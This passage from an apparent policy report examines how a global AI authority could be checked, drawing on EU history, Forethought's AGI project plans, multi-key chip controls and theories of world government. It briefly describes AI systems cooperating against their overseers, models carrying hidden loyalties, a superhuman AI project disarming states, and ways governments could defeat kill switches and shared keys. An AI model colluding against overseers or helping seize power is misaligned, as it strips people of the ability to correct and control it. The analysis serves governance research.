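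Most withdrawals are attempts to negotiate. By some estimates, states never carry out about nine in ten threats to leave, yet some of these threats still win concessions. In 2018 the United States threatened to quit the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, obtained lower costs and stayed. This concession to one government gave people who send and receive letters no new control over the organisation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that withdrawal alone rarely causes deep reform.

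The effect on the organisation depends on who leaves. In a separate study of 532 organisations, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that losing a founding member can hasten an organisation's end. The departure of an economically powerful state is often associated with reform or the state's return, and with the organisation's survival. The United States and China would probably be both founders and the largest economies in an AI authority, so it is hard to say which finding would apply if either left.

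All these figures measure membership, so they do not show when a government stays in an organisation but stops paying, as the United States has done at the chemical weapons watchdog. They may therefore make international organisations look healthier than they are.

### The growth of the European Parliament

The European Union is the strongest case for the theory. Its executive, the European Commission, proposes laws for some 450 million people and can fine companies billions of euros. An elected parliament can dismiss the Commission, and both have become much more powerful since the 1950s. The EU's authority has also provoked opposition. It had 15 years of legitimacy crisis, more than any other organisation in the study reviewed in Global Policy.

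Its predecessor, the European Coal and Steel Community, began work in 1952. Six governments gave a High Authority, the forerunner of the Commission, the power to fine coal and steel companies. The founding treaty also created a court and an assembly of 78 members, whom national parliaments could choose from among their own members. The assembly could not pass laws, but with a two-thirds vote it could force the High Authority to resign.

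The assembly, which began calling itself the European Parliament in 1962, gained power in steps. In April 1970 governments gave the Community its own sources of revenue, which national parliaments would no longer control, and gave the European Parliament a say over part of the budget. A 1975 treaty let it reject the whole budget. Voters elected its members directly for the first time in June 1979, and that December the new Parliament rejected the budget. Treaties in the 1980s and 1990s then made it a real legislator while removing national vetoes in many areas.

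The political scientist Berthold Rittberger argues in *Building Europe's Parliament* (2005) that the two developments were connected. Each transfer of power to Europe weakened national parliaments, and governments found this hard to justify unless a European parliament made up for some of the loss. If Rittberger is right, more authority did lead to more constraint, but mainly because governments thought it right or in their interest, with little pressure from the public. The Parliament also used small opportunities to gain power. In 1980 the European Court of Justice annulled a regulation on isoglucose, a sweetener, because governments had adopted it without waiting for the Parliament's opinion. From then on the Parliament could delay a law by withholding its opinion.

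Turnout in European elections fell from 62% in 1979 to below 43% in 2014, even as the Parliament gained power, and recovered only to about 51% by 2024. Some voters opposed the whole project. The French and the Dutch rejected a European constitution in 2005, and the British voted to leave the EU in 2016. So the Parliament's formal capacity grew much more steadily than the active support of the society it represents.

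### The Commission's resignation in 1999

In late 1998 Paul van Buitenen, a Dutch auditor at the Commission, gave members of the Parliament documents about fraud and favouritism. The Commission suspended him on half pay. That December the Parliament refused to approve the accounts for 1996. In January 1999 a motion to dismiss the Commission failed by 232 votes to 293, but the Parliament and the Commission agreed to let five independent experts investigate.

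The experts reported on 15 March. They found no commissioner who had profited personally from fraud, but found that Édith Cresson, a former French prime minister, had given her dentist a job he was not qualified for. They wrote that it was becoming difficult to find anyone with "even the slightest sense of responsibility". The Parliament's largest party groups now favoured dismissal, and all twenty commissioners resigned that night.

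The Commission's fall was a far better result than the removal of José Bustani at the chemical weapons watchdog. An investigation came first, and no single government could have brought the Commission down by threatening to withhold money. Its fall also depended on several constraints together, as the auditor had the evidence, journalists publicised it, and the Parliament could use it.

It is less clear whether the Commission became more capable as a result. Within months the EU had a new anti-fraud office, and the Commission later reformed its finances and staffing. In 2020 governments trusted it to borrow up to 750 billion euros for pandemic recovery, which they might not have done if it still had its 1999 reputation. But that was twenty-one years and several crises later. Some officials complained that the new financial controls made the Commission slower, and governments often led in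 its place during the euro crisis.

A dispute over bank data fits the second claim more closely. In February 2010 the Parliament rejected an agreement that would have given American counter-terrorism investigators access to records of European bank transfers. Negotiators added safeguards, including a requirement that the EU's police agency, Europol, check each American request. The Parliament accepted the new version in July, so the programme continued with broader consent than before. In 2011, however, Europol's data protection supervisors reported that the requests were too vague to check properly and that Europol had approved them all.

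### What a global AI authority would lack

The European Parliament has power partly because its members can claim to speak for voters. Nobody could hold comparable elections for a worldwide AI assembly while so many governments prevent free elections at home. If those governments sent appointed members instead, the assembly would mostly repeat the positions they already took as member states.

The EU also has a supreme court that national courts generally obey. In 1963 and 1964, the European Court of Justice ruled that people could rely on European law before national judges and that it took priority over national law. National courts gradually accepted this, with some reservations, and the German constitutional court openly defied a European ruling in 2020. A government that ignores European law therefore usually has to face its own judges. A new AI tribunal would lack this support from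 national judges in most countries, and in some of them judges could not safely defy their own government.

The third advantage is free association. A country must be a democracy to join the EU, although Hungary under Viktor Orbán showed that a member can move away from democracy afterwards. Unions, newspapers and campaign groups can usually operate in every member state and across borders. Van Buitenen took a serious risk, but he could talk to politicians and the press without expecting to go to prison. An engineer in an authoritarian state who reported abuses by AI inspectors might not be able to do the same.

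EU members also share a market that none of them wants to lose, and they do not see one another as military threats. Even with these advantages, they took decades to build a strong parliament. The EU shows that authority and constraint can grow together above the state, but it also suggests that this requires conditions much like those inside a democracy.

### Authority first or constraints first

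It took forty-seven years from the first meeting of the coal and steel assembly until a Commission resigned for fear of being dismissed. AI develops much faster. When the Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Legislators added some, but the law entered into force only in August 2024, by which time companies had replaced the early models several times.

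Governments that had just suffered an AI disaster would therefore be tempted to create a strong authority at once and work out the checks later. Some political scientists, including Samuel Huntington and Francis Fukuyama, have argued that successful countries developed in roughly that order, with a strong state first and democracy afterwards. Acemoglu and Robinson reject this. In their model, a state that becomes too powerful relative to society stops democracy from developing, and the longer the imbalance lasts, the harder it is to reverse.

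Euro governments built a new authority in a hurry in May 2010, when they agreed over a weekend on a fund to rescue members that could no longer borrow. In 2012 they replaced it with a permanent fund under a separate treaty, outside the EU's normal institutions. The fund lent on condition that governments cut spending or raised taxes, and the European Parliament had no vote on those terms. The German parliament did, because Germany's constitutional court insisted on it. German legislators therefore had more say over the rescue of Greece than the European Parliament did. When a new authority has no checks of its own, the existing institutions of its strongest members may be the only ones that can constrain it.

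Constraints added late can still work, as the Ombudsperson for the Security Council's terrorism list shows, but they can take years to arrive. In that time, an unchecked AI authority might decide which companies survive and which countries can develop the technology at all. Compensation paid later would not give a country the AI industry it had been prevented from building.

Insisting on complete constraints before creating an authority is also risky. In 1952 the six members of the coal and steel community signed a treaty for a European army, and the following year their parliamentarians drafted a plan for a political community with an elected chamber to oversee it. The French National Assembly blocked the army treaty in August 1954, and the plan for a political community was abandoned as well. The elaborate plans for democratic control were only part of the reason, since many French deputies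 feared German rearmament or wanted to keep a national army. But the outcome gives reason to doubt that having no authority is the safe option. West Germany rearmed anyway and joined NATO in 1955, and no elected European assembly has ever had power over NATO. If the founders of an AI authority argued over its constitution until the project collapsed, the companies and governments leading in AI would keep making the decisions, and most people would have no more say than before.

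The coal and steel treaty avoided both problems by creating an authority together with a court and an assembly that could dismiss it. Neither was strong at first, but both could grow. An AI treaty could copy this by letting each new power take effect only when the matching check was ready. Inspectors might begin work when the tribunal had its judges, and licensing might wait until companies and other affected people could appeal. A government that wanted no inspections could then try to delay the judges' appointment, as the United States has done at the World Trade Organization, so the treaty should name the first judges.

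The authority and its constraints could still change at different speeds. An authority with the discretion to lower a computing limit could do so in a week, while a new right of appeal might need an amendment that every member had to ratify. Over several years, the authority could acquire many powers that its founders had not thought to constrain. The treaty could prevent some of this by automatically placing every new power under the tribunal's jurisdiction, so that nobody had to negotiate a check after the authority had begun to use the power.

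## An authority that commands advanced AI

A tribunal can rule on every new power that an AI authority acquires, but its rulings will have little effect if the authority no longer depends on people who obey the tribunal. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against a moratorium on AI research, warns that the global bodies needed to enforce one would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. The usual reply is that governments can stop an abusive authority by withdrawing the staff, money, information and force that international bodies need from states.

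The record of existing bodies, including the chemical weapons watchdog's budget crisis, mostly supports this reply. But those bodies all rely on people to do their work, and an authority with very capable AI might need much less from governments.

### What the authority might no longer need

The argument for this has a premise about each of the four things governments supply. Most of the writing behind it is about companies and national governments, so applying the argument to an international regulator extends it.

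AI systems could replace the officials whom governments now lend to international bodies. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, notes that people trying to seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies. The attempt can fail if enough of them refuse, but AI could do their work instead. Human staff can also leak documents, as Paul van Buitenen did at the European Commission. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that, in a national government, even an AI that served its user perfectly would be catastrophic if the user was staging a coup.

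Automated staff would still need data centres, electricity and replacement chips, and a host country could cut the power. The authority would therefore still depend on states, though automation might reduce their number to a handful.

The authority could earn its own money by selling AI services. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how, once a firm has cut its workforce and reorganised around AI, the supplier could raise the price and take much of the firm's profit. A government that had automated its hospitals and tax office would be in a similar position. An authority with this income could ignore members' threats to withhold contributions. That would have some advantages, since José Bustani might have kept his job at the chemical weapons watchdog if it had not needed American money. But it would also protect a director who deserved to be dismissed.

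Monitoring would need less cooperation if chips reported their own use, but the few countries that make advanced chips would first have to agree to it.

The last premise is that control of the strongest AI systems would give the authority leverage over states. Carvalho argues that the American AI industry could in effect call a strike in another country by denying it access to AI. Individuals and organisations out of favour might find their AI agents performing badly and be unable to prove that anyone had interfered. An international authority would have the same leverage only if it had no serious competitor, because otherwise its customers could go elsewhere.

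This last premise matters most. An authority with its own staff, income and data could resist pressure from governments but could not make a powerful state obey. If it also had the only superhuman AI, its power might so far exceed theirs that governments would stop trying to compete, as the weaker player does in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

### People whom governments no longer need

Governments might also come to depend less on their own people. Carvalho uses Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier work on why European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Riots and strikes threatened the elites' safety and factories, and the elites needed healthy, educated workers. Carvalho describes a future in which AI and robots do most of the work, so strikes no longer cost owners money and a country's military strength no longer depends on its population.

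Protest might become harder too. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, which helped suppress it. Tax revenue would depend less on wages and more on the AI companies, which could then influence public spending.

If this happened, governments could still restrain an AI authority, but they would have less reason to do so on their people's behalf. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Oil states offer a rough comparison. Many governments that depend on oil revenue have been able to ignore their people, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one. Institutions that are strong before the money arrives may therefore survive it. Among other measures, Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials, because this would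 make it harder for a narrow elite to control who got in.

### How an AI project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note that the group describes as work in progress, explains how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could end up ruling the world without anyone planning it. It assumes that developers can make an AI reliably follow the aims they give it. By default, the project's governing board would choose those aims.

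If AGI quickly led to AI far beyond human ability, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing such a system. It could give power back, for example by publishing its models. But everyone else would have to rely on its choice to do so, which is what Acemoglu and Robinson mean by dominance.

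How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how far the project can get without outside help. Forethought says nobody knows these things yet, but that the evidence does not rule out the extreme case.

Whether an AI project could become a world government also depends on who runs it. A private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. No higher government can do this to a national government's project, although other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips. A group of governments would be even harder to stop from outside, because it would have more military power and fewer opponents, and it might include the whole chip supply chain.

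Yet Forethought recommends a group of governments, because the other members could oppose any one that became authoritarian. The proposal trades some of the outside checks on the project for checks within it, which is worthwhile only if the members can stop one another.

Forethought's other recommendations, all weakly held, are that:

- Governments should lead the project, since company boards have no experience of governing political power.
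- The members should be democracies.
- The first arrangement should be temporary.
- Votes should be weighted between countries and then fixed, so that no country can gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens.
- Countries outside should get large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty.

The most controversial preference is for democracies over a worldwide membership. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept global democracy. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Finally, it argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people increases the number of people represented more than a hundred-million-fold, while expanding the coalition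 to all 8 billion increases it by a few dozen times at most.

That last argument is about the variety of views among those in charge, which is a real benefit. But it has little bearing on the safety of those outside, who would have to trust assurances they could not enforce.

### Overseers who cannot follow the reasoning

In Forethought's world government, people would give the orders, at least at first. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, considers what would happen if an AI held the authority itself. The imagined system is far more capable than any human institution but has a limited job, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or replace the system, and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes the system sincerely tries to do its job.

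The paper derives six conditions from political theory and AI safety research and tests each on an existing institution before applying it to the AI.

| Condition | Existing case | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Secret software used in sentencing in Wisconsin | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability: others can demand explanations and impose penalties | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
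| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress, but disputed |
| Non-domination: people can effectively contest its power | European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: it does only what lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience: the wider system survives if it fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

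Rost argues that if nobody understood the AI, all the checks on it would fail together, because each requires somebody who can judge the AI's work. By contrast, the checks on a central bank can work independently. If the bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor, check inflation for themselves and appoint someone else. The usual advice to add more checks would therefore achieve little with an AI that nobody understands.

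An obvious objection is that a superhuman system was bound to fail Rost's standards, because they require people to understand it. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions and that they separate problems engineers might solve from those they cannot. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but the result still depends heavily on whether the AI's reasoning is hidden or beyond human understanding. People could have understood the Wisconsin software, but its developer kept it secret by claiming commercial confidentiality. Rost accepts that the verdict on legitimacy would change if better tools could make an AI's reasoning understandable.

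People can also check some answers without following how an AI found them. If an AI reported a hidden data centre, inspectors could visit the site. They would have no such way to check a claim that a banned model would have caused a disaster. Rost suggests limiting such systems to work whose results people can assess, and having several AIs check one another. The second idea would help only if the AIs did not share faults or cooperate against their overseers.

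Rost's conditions are also relevant to an authority run by people. If its officials alone could use the strongest AI, a tribunal might understand the officials but be unable to judge the AI's advice they were following.

### The authority may have the weaker AI

An international regulator today would be more likely to have too little AI than too much. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) observes that most closed models (those not released for others to run) come from American companies or from Chinese companies policed by their government. It also reports that the American government opposed Anthropic's pledge to give more companies access to Mythos, a model with strong security skills. An authority might have to rent its AI from the companies it inspected, under export rules set by the states it was supposed to supervise. That would make it closer to a Paper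 Leviathan than to a world government.

Advanced AI could also become so cheap that nobody controls it. Carvalho considers this possibility because DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, matched leading American models with much less computing power. If small organisations could run equally good systems, no supplier could threaten to cut them off. Carvalho still thinks that power could concentrate in the companies that sell AI applications, or that governments could restrict the technology and recreate a monopoly. Cheap AI would also make forbidden projects easier to hide, so it would protect people from the authority partly by making the authority ineffective.

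Those who constrain the authority could use AI too. A tribunal might search a data centre's records in hours, and a campaign group could test a technical claim without hiring specialists. A small country's diplomats could analyse a proposed rule as thoroughly as a great power's. This would narrow the gap in expertise that holds back campaigners and smaller governments.

But they would need AI that the authority and the companies could not switch off or tamper with. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes public AI infrastructure, so that states and people do not depend entirely on companies, and oversight bodies that can compel evidence. Carvalho wants democracies outside the United States to develop their own systems. Denmark already has an AI supercomputer, Gefion, but it runs on chips from the American company Nvidia. A worldwide ban on frontier training outside one project would rule out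 the most capable of these independent systems. The project's founders would therefore need to guarantee its tribunal and other overseers the use of its best models, on computers that the project's managers did not control.

### Verifying and building

The risk of a de facto world government comes mainly from an authority that builds or holds frontier AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an authority that would track chips and check training but not develop frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers both an inspection agency and an American-led project with allies, which would eventually carry out most of the largest training runs. It concedes that the project would concentrate power further, reducing the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one.

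An intermediate kind of authority would build no AI, but its rules would run on everyone's chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine a security processor that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof case. In a verification agreement, the processor would only prove what the chip had been doing. The owner would know what was being checked and could refuse, and other states would have to decide how to respond. In a ruleset agreement, the chip itself would not run forbidden work, such as training a very large model that had not passed safety checks.

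The table compares what each kind of authority would need from states. It is a judgment about institutions that do not yet exist.

| Need | Verifies only | Sets rules on chips | Builds frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Inspectors whom states admit | Engineers and some inspectors | Increasingly its own AI |
| Money | Members' contributions | Members' contributions | Sales of AI services |
| Information | Proof that owners can refuse to give | Less needed, since chips enforce the rules | Its own records, plus monitoring of others |
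| Force | Retaliation by members | Chips that refuse forbidden work | Control of access to AI, perhaps weapons |

Aarne and Petrie think a verification agreement could last even though states are free to leave it, a freedom that protects them from abuse. A simplified version of their calculation shows why. Suppose the existing balance of power is worth 1 to a state, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A state that cheats first and has a 75% chance of winning can expect 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125, which is more than the 1 it gets by complying. If the race also carries a probability p of catastrophe, the expected value of cheating falls to 1.125 × (1 − p). This is less than 1 once p is above about 11%, and a lower risk is enough to deter cheating if catastrophe is worse than losing. Governments that believed the risk was only 2% would still be tempted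 to cheat.

Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be more stable than binding rules. If one state cheated, the others could abandon the limits at once, whereas under binding rules they would first have to find a way to free their own chips. Binding rules would be better only if a few hours of cheating could give someone a decisive advantage.

A verifying authority could gradually turn into one that holds frontier AI. Inspectors need to test the strongest models, and keeping copies would be convenient. A treaty could require them to test models on the developer's premises and take away only the results.

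### Splitting control of chips and models

If governments do create an authority that builds AI, they can try to prevent anyone from using its systems alone. The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project's nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Forethought would give the United States 52% of the votes and half of the computing power because it doubts the country would join otherwise.

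The data centres would be spread across the founding countries, and the leaders of each country would have access to switches that could shut them down. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project after it succeeds. But a government can send engineers into the data centres on its territory to disconnect the switches. The United States could do this most easily, since half of the computers would be on its soil. And if one founder could use the switches alone, it could threaten to stop the whole project whenever it lost a vote.

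The plan would encrypt the models' weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a model. Each founder would hold a part, and decrypting the weights would take two thirds of the nine founders, or six. Six governments acting together could defeat this, as could a thief who copied the weights while the model was running, when the computers must be able to read them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that encrypt weights before they leave the device and let only certain other chips decrypt them. It warns that early versions may be less secure, and that breaking into a single device could be enough to extract a model.

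Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Forethought's draft treaty includes only the vote requirement. Up to 23% of the shares would be for sale to new members, including companies, which would have no votes. If companies bought all of these shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, and could take major decisions alone under the draft treaty. The founders could prevent this by adding the requirement for their agreement to the treaty.

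### Keys held by several states

Rules built into chips need a different kind of protection, because whoever can update them can decide what everyone else may compute. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that chips accept an update only if enough parties named in advance have approved it, and that outsiders be able to check for backdoors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that no single government, company or regulator should control enforcement. It cites a warning that even allies might avoid chips that someone else could switch off remotely.

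In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign every change with their own cryptographic keys. Each update expires after perhaps three months, so nobody can keep using old rules. If the signatories cannot agree on new rules, a majority can extend the current ones.

Several groups could defeat this arrangement:

- If there are three signatories, two could refuse an extension and demand concessions from the third.
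- If one signature is enough for an extension, a state could secretly keep some of its chips on old, looser rules after agreeing to new ones.
- A state that found a way to break the protection on its own chips could veto any change and become the only one not bound by the rules.
- Countries able to make chips could gradually leave by producing new ones without the security processor, although others would have time to notice.

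Smaller states could share one key as a bloc, but states without a key would have to accept whatever the signatories agreed. A state could also sabotage chips during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one chip in every thousand, which would give inspectors a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. Each device could also contain two processors, one from each rival bloc, and lock if their outputs differ. This protects everyone unless the blocs collude.

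Switching off a particular owner's chips calls for the opposite rule. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a permit from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip working. An owner would then lose access only if all of those states refused, so one hostile government could not shut off a foreign university's chips. But one friendly government could also protect a dangerous developer.

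### AI that refuses, mandates that stay small and dates that hold

The authority's AI staff might refuse improper orders. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power would need, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. The company also tells Claude to consider whether those seeking power are using fair methods, acting openly and answering to courts, elections or a free press. An authority could require its own AI to follow similar rules, but the people who train the model could remove them or add a hidden loyalty. Officials could also deceive the AI, which often cannot verify what users tell it. An order passed by a lawful vote might also look legitimate to it, even if the order harmed everyone outside the coalition. Outside experts would need to test the exact version in use, and test it again after every update.

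A limited mandate could confine the authority to frontier AI and forbid it to run police forces or armies. Rost identifies three ways such limits fail. Legislatures may hand over more tasks because the authority does its first ones well. The authority may exceed its powers in a crisis and get approval afterwards. Or it may point out, correctly, that its subject overlaps with others, as AI does with energy, medicine and defence. Member governments could therefore undo the limits themselves through a series of reasonable decisions. A court could enforce the limits, but it could not overrule members who lawfully chose to change them.

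Chips could protect some freedoms more directly. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would permanently allow small computations, whatever rules came later, and compare this protection to a bill of rights. It would be hard to build and would have to remain safe as better algorithms made small computations more powerful.

The last safeguard is an expiry date. Forethought's model is Intelsat, an international organisation that launched its first communications satellite in 1965. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States had 60.1% of the votes under interim terms that it had agreed to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969 and permanent agreements took effect in 1973. Domestic satellites, regional systems and fibre-optic cables later competed with Intelsat, and it became a private company in 2001.

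An AI project with a legal monopoly would not face that kind of competition. Its board could ignore an expiry date if nobody could make it stop by then. Forethought's draft sets the deadline at five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first, and defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. By that point, the project might no longer need anything from the other founders. They would have more leverage if its mandate expired before each larger training run, while the project still needed their money and chips.

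## Other ways to bind power without a world state

The founders of an AI project can hold it to an expiry date only while it still needs something from them. Acemoglu and Robinson would expect lasting pressure to come from an organised society. Other theorists look to governments that constrain one another, to many institutions with none in charge, or to the voters of a democratic world state. Of these three ideas, only the one about many institutions has a developed version for AI. Applying the other two to AI extends them, as does applying the corridor theory.

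All of these approaches must handle the same hard case, in which a major power signs a ban on certain AI models and then trains one in secret.

### Governments that tie one another's hands

Daniel Deudney starts from the same two dangers as Acemoglu and Robinson: violence without a common authority and oppression by a strong one. In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), he argues that there is an alternative to both anarchy and hierarchy. He calls it negarchy, an arrangement in which the members restrain one another and their common government. The wider approach is known as republican security theory.

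Deudney's main example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. He does not count the union as a real state, because the federal government had no monopoly of legitimate force, but its members had too little autonomy to be separate countries. The Constitution made it harder for them to fight one another by barring them from keeping troops in peacetime without the consent of Congress. They kept their militias, though, which made them harder for the federal government to coerce. James Madison calculated in 1788 that the country could support a federal army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, against a militia of nearly half a million. In 1812 the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to hand over their militias for a war with Britain that they opposed.

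This arrangement survived some serious disputes. In 1832 South Carolina declared that federal tariffs had no force on its territory. President Andrew Jackson threatened to send troops, and no other state took South Carolina's side. Congress authorised force but also lowered the tariff, and South Carolina backed down.

In 1860 and 1861, eleven southern states left the union after voters elected a president who opposed the spread of slavery. The four-year war to bring them back killed about 700,000 people and left the federal government much stronger. Deudney accepts that the war ended the system. So if a powerful group of members defects, the others may have to fight it, and winning can create the hierarchy they wanted to avoid.

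An AI treaty would start from a worse position than the early United States did. Virginia, the largest state in 1790, had about a fifth of the American population. The United States and China dominate frontier AI so heavily that the other members could hardly restrain one of them without help from the other.

Mutual restraint also does little for people who have no say in any of the governments. The number of enslaved Americans grew to nearly four million under this system, partly because southern states could block federal interference. An AI agreement among great powers could likewise be stable but leave everyone else unprotected.

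Deudney argues in his later book *Bounding Power* that as technology advances, people have to avoid both anarchy and hierarchy over a larger area, according to the book's publisher, Princeton University Press. He concludes that the world now needs a government, but one built on mutual restraint.

Inoguchi explains in a review of *Bounding Power* (2008) that restraints can be material as well as political. A mountain range can protect a country, and so can its neighbours' lack of advanced weapons. By this reasoning, the need for huge numbers of scarce chips already restrains AI development, though nobody designed it to. Better algorithms will weaken that restraint, and governments would then have to build a replacement. Aarne and Petrie's chips, which accept new rules only if several powers sign them, are close to what the theory requires.

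Inoguchi objects that Deudney does not explain how the world could reach such a government without the violence and hierarchy it is supposed to prevent. In *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, Marquis and Coyne reject the idea that the early American system could work internationally at all. The American states had advantages that today's AI powers lack, including a common language and a recent victory over a common enemy.

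### Many institutions and no centre

In 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. Less than a year later, the search for a single institution had faded, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper predicted a regime complex instead, a set of overlapping international arrangements in which no institution has authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way, with a UN convention, a scientific panel, development banks, a separate treaty on the ozone layer, and coalitions of cities and investors.

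The Carnegie Endowment paper gives three reasons why this suits AI. Governments can work on the science, on access for poorer countries and on military uses at the same time in different places. They can choose different members for each task, so a quarrel about weapons need not delay a common safety test. And they can start with declarations and voluntary standards, because a treaty may take years to negotiate and ratify.

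A regime complex constrains power mainly by dividing it. Nobody could abuse authority over all of AI, because nobody would have it. One institution can also check another. The European judges who ruled for Yassin Kadi were not part of the UN, and the Security Council had no practical way to overrule them. The legal scholar Nico Krisch defends this kind of disorder in *Beyond Constitutionalism* (2010), arguing that people can keep contesting decisions if no institution has the last word.

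Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that fragmentation mostly serves powerful states. A large government can send experts to every forum and move an issue to whichever one suits it. Small countries find it hard to form alliances when each body deals with one narrow subject, because they cannot trade support on one issue for support on another.

The early record on AI fits their argument. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, cites a UN finding that seven wealthy countries belonged to all of the most prominent governance initiatives, while more than a hundred belonged to none. The finding predates the UN's Global Dialogue, which gave many of them a hearing. The same essay suggests that the most important divide may be between governments and companies. In 2022, companies released all but three of the dozens of significant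 models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Dividing power among governments may therefore leave the companies' power intact.

The Carnegie paper acknowledges that a regime complex can have gaps and duplication, and that it makes governments harder to hold to account. It cites cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers has left the rules there extremely fragmented. Dangerous AI development could go unchecked if, for example, a standards body declined to look at a model because it was military and an arms control body ignored it because a private company had built it.

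A regime complex is hard to destroy because, if the strongest member leaves one institution, the others can carry on. But the complex is less able to punish that member for leaving, since the member loses little and can set up a rival forum.

### The case for a world republic

Supporters of a democratic world state reply that power can be divided without being controlled. Koenig-Archibugi (2024), in *The Universal Republic*, points out that governments today help enforce international law only when they choose to. He quotes the jurist Hans Kelsen, who complained in 1946 that the veto placed the Security Council's five permanent members above UN law.

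Koenig-Archibugi's universal republic would make binding rules on important matters, raise taxes and use force if necessary. Citizens would choose its leaders in free elections and deal with it directly, not only through their national governments. It would be a federation that left most decisions to national and local authorities. It would need enough strength to protect its citizens from outsiders but not a monopoly of force, which makes it looser than a world state in the strict sense.

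To test whether such a republic could stay democratic, Koenig-Archibugi built statistical models of how long democracy has lasted in most countries over 120 years, using geographical, economic, cultural and social data. He then entered the values for the whole world, as if it were one country, and estimated how long democracy would survive there. He concludes that a universal republic is viable and achievable enough to deserve serious consideration, but he does not predict that it will happen. However, every country in the data had neighbours, so the models cannot show how having none would affect democracy in a world state.

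Alexander Wendt argued in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that people and groups want others to recognise them as equals, and struggle against anyone who refuses. As weapons become more destructive, denying recognition becomes more dangerous, even for the strong. Wendt argued that this pushes states through shared rules and collective security towards a common monopoly of legitimate force. He thought a world empire would not last, because conquered peoples would keep resisting.

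Advanced AI could interrupt this process by giving one power a decisive military lead. That power could then safely refuse recognition to everyone else, because their resistance might no longer threaten it.

In a world republic, elections, courts and the division of powers between levels of government would constrain power, but they would not stop the strongest member from rebelling if it had kept its own army. Koenig-Archibugi cites Immanuel Kant's remark that no single state in a true world republic would have enough forces to fight the republic. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of power politics, thought that even the prospect of a world government would lead states to prepare for a world civil war.

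Governments have never given an international body the armed forces it would need. *Silicon Sovereigns* recounts campaigns for an international air force from the 1920s to the 1940s. Many early proposals amounted to one country's aircraft flying under an international flag. The UN Charter then committed states to negotiate agreements "as soon as possible" to provide the Security Council with troops, but they have never concluded one.

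Membership is another difficulty. Proposals for a federal union usually assume that the members are democracies, and the Streit Council's *Why Federalism* (2025) admits that supporters have repeatedly put off deciding what to do about China. A republic of democracies alone would leave out one of the two leading AI powers and would have to deal with a secret Chinese project from the outside, as any other alliance would.

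### Kant's warning

Opponents of a world state often cite Kant's phrase "soulless despotism", from his 1795 essay on peace (volume 8, page 367 of the standard German edition). Mary Gregor's translation (page 336 of the 1996 Cambridge edition) and Jonathan Bennett's modern version both use this wording.

In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant prefers a world of separate states, despite its constant risk of war, to a universal monarchy formed when one power outgrows the rest. He argues that laws weaken as a government extends its reach, and that the resulting despotism finally collapses into anarchy. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, a Despotic Leviathan would turn into an Absent one. Kant wanted peace to rest on what Bennett translates as "lively level competition" between peoples. This resembles the Red Queen effect, except that the competitors are states.

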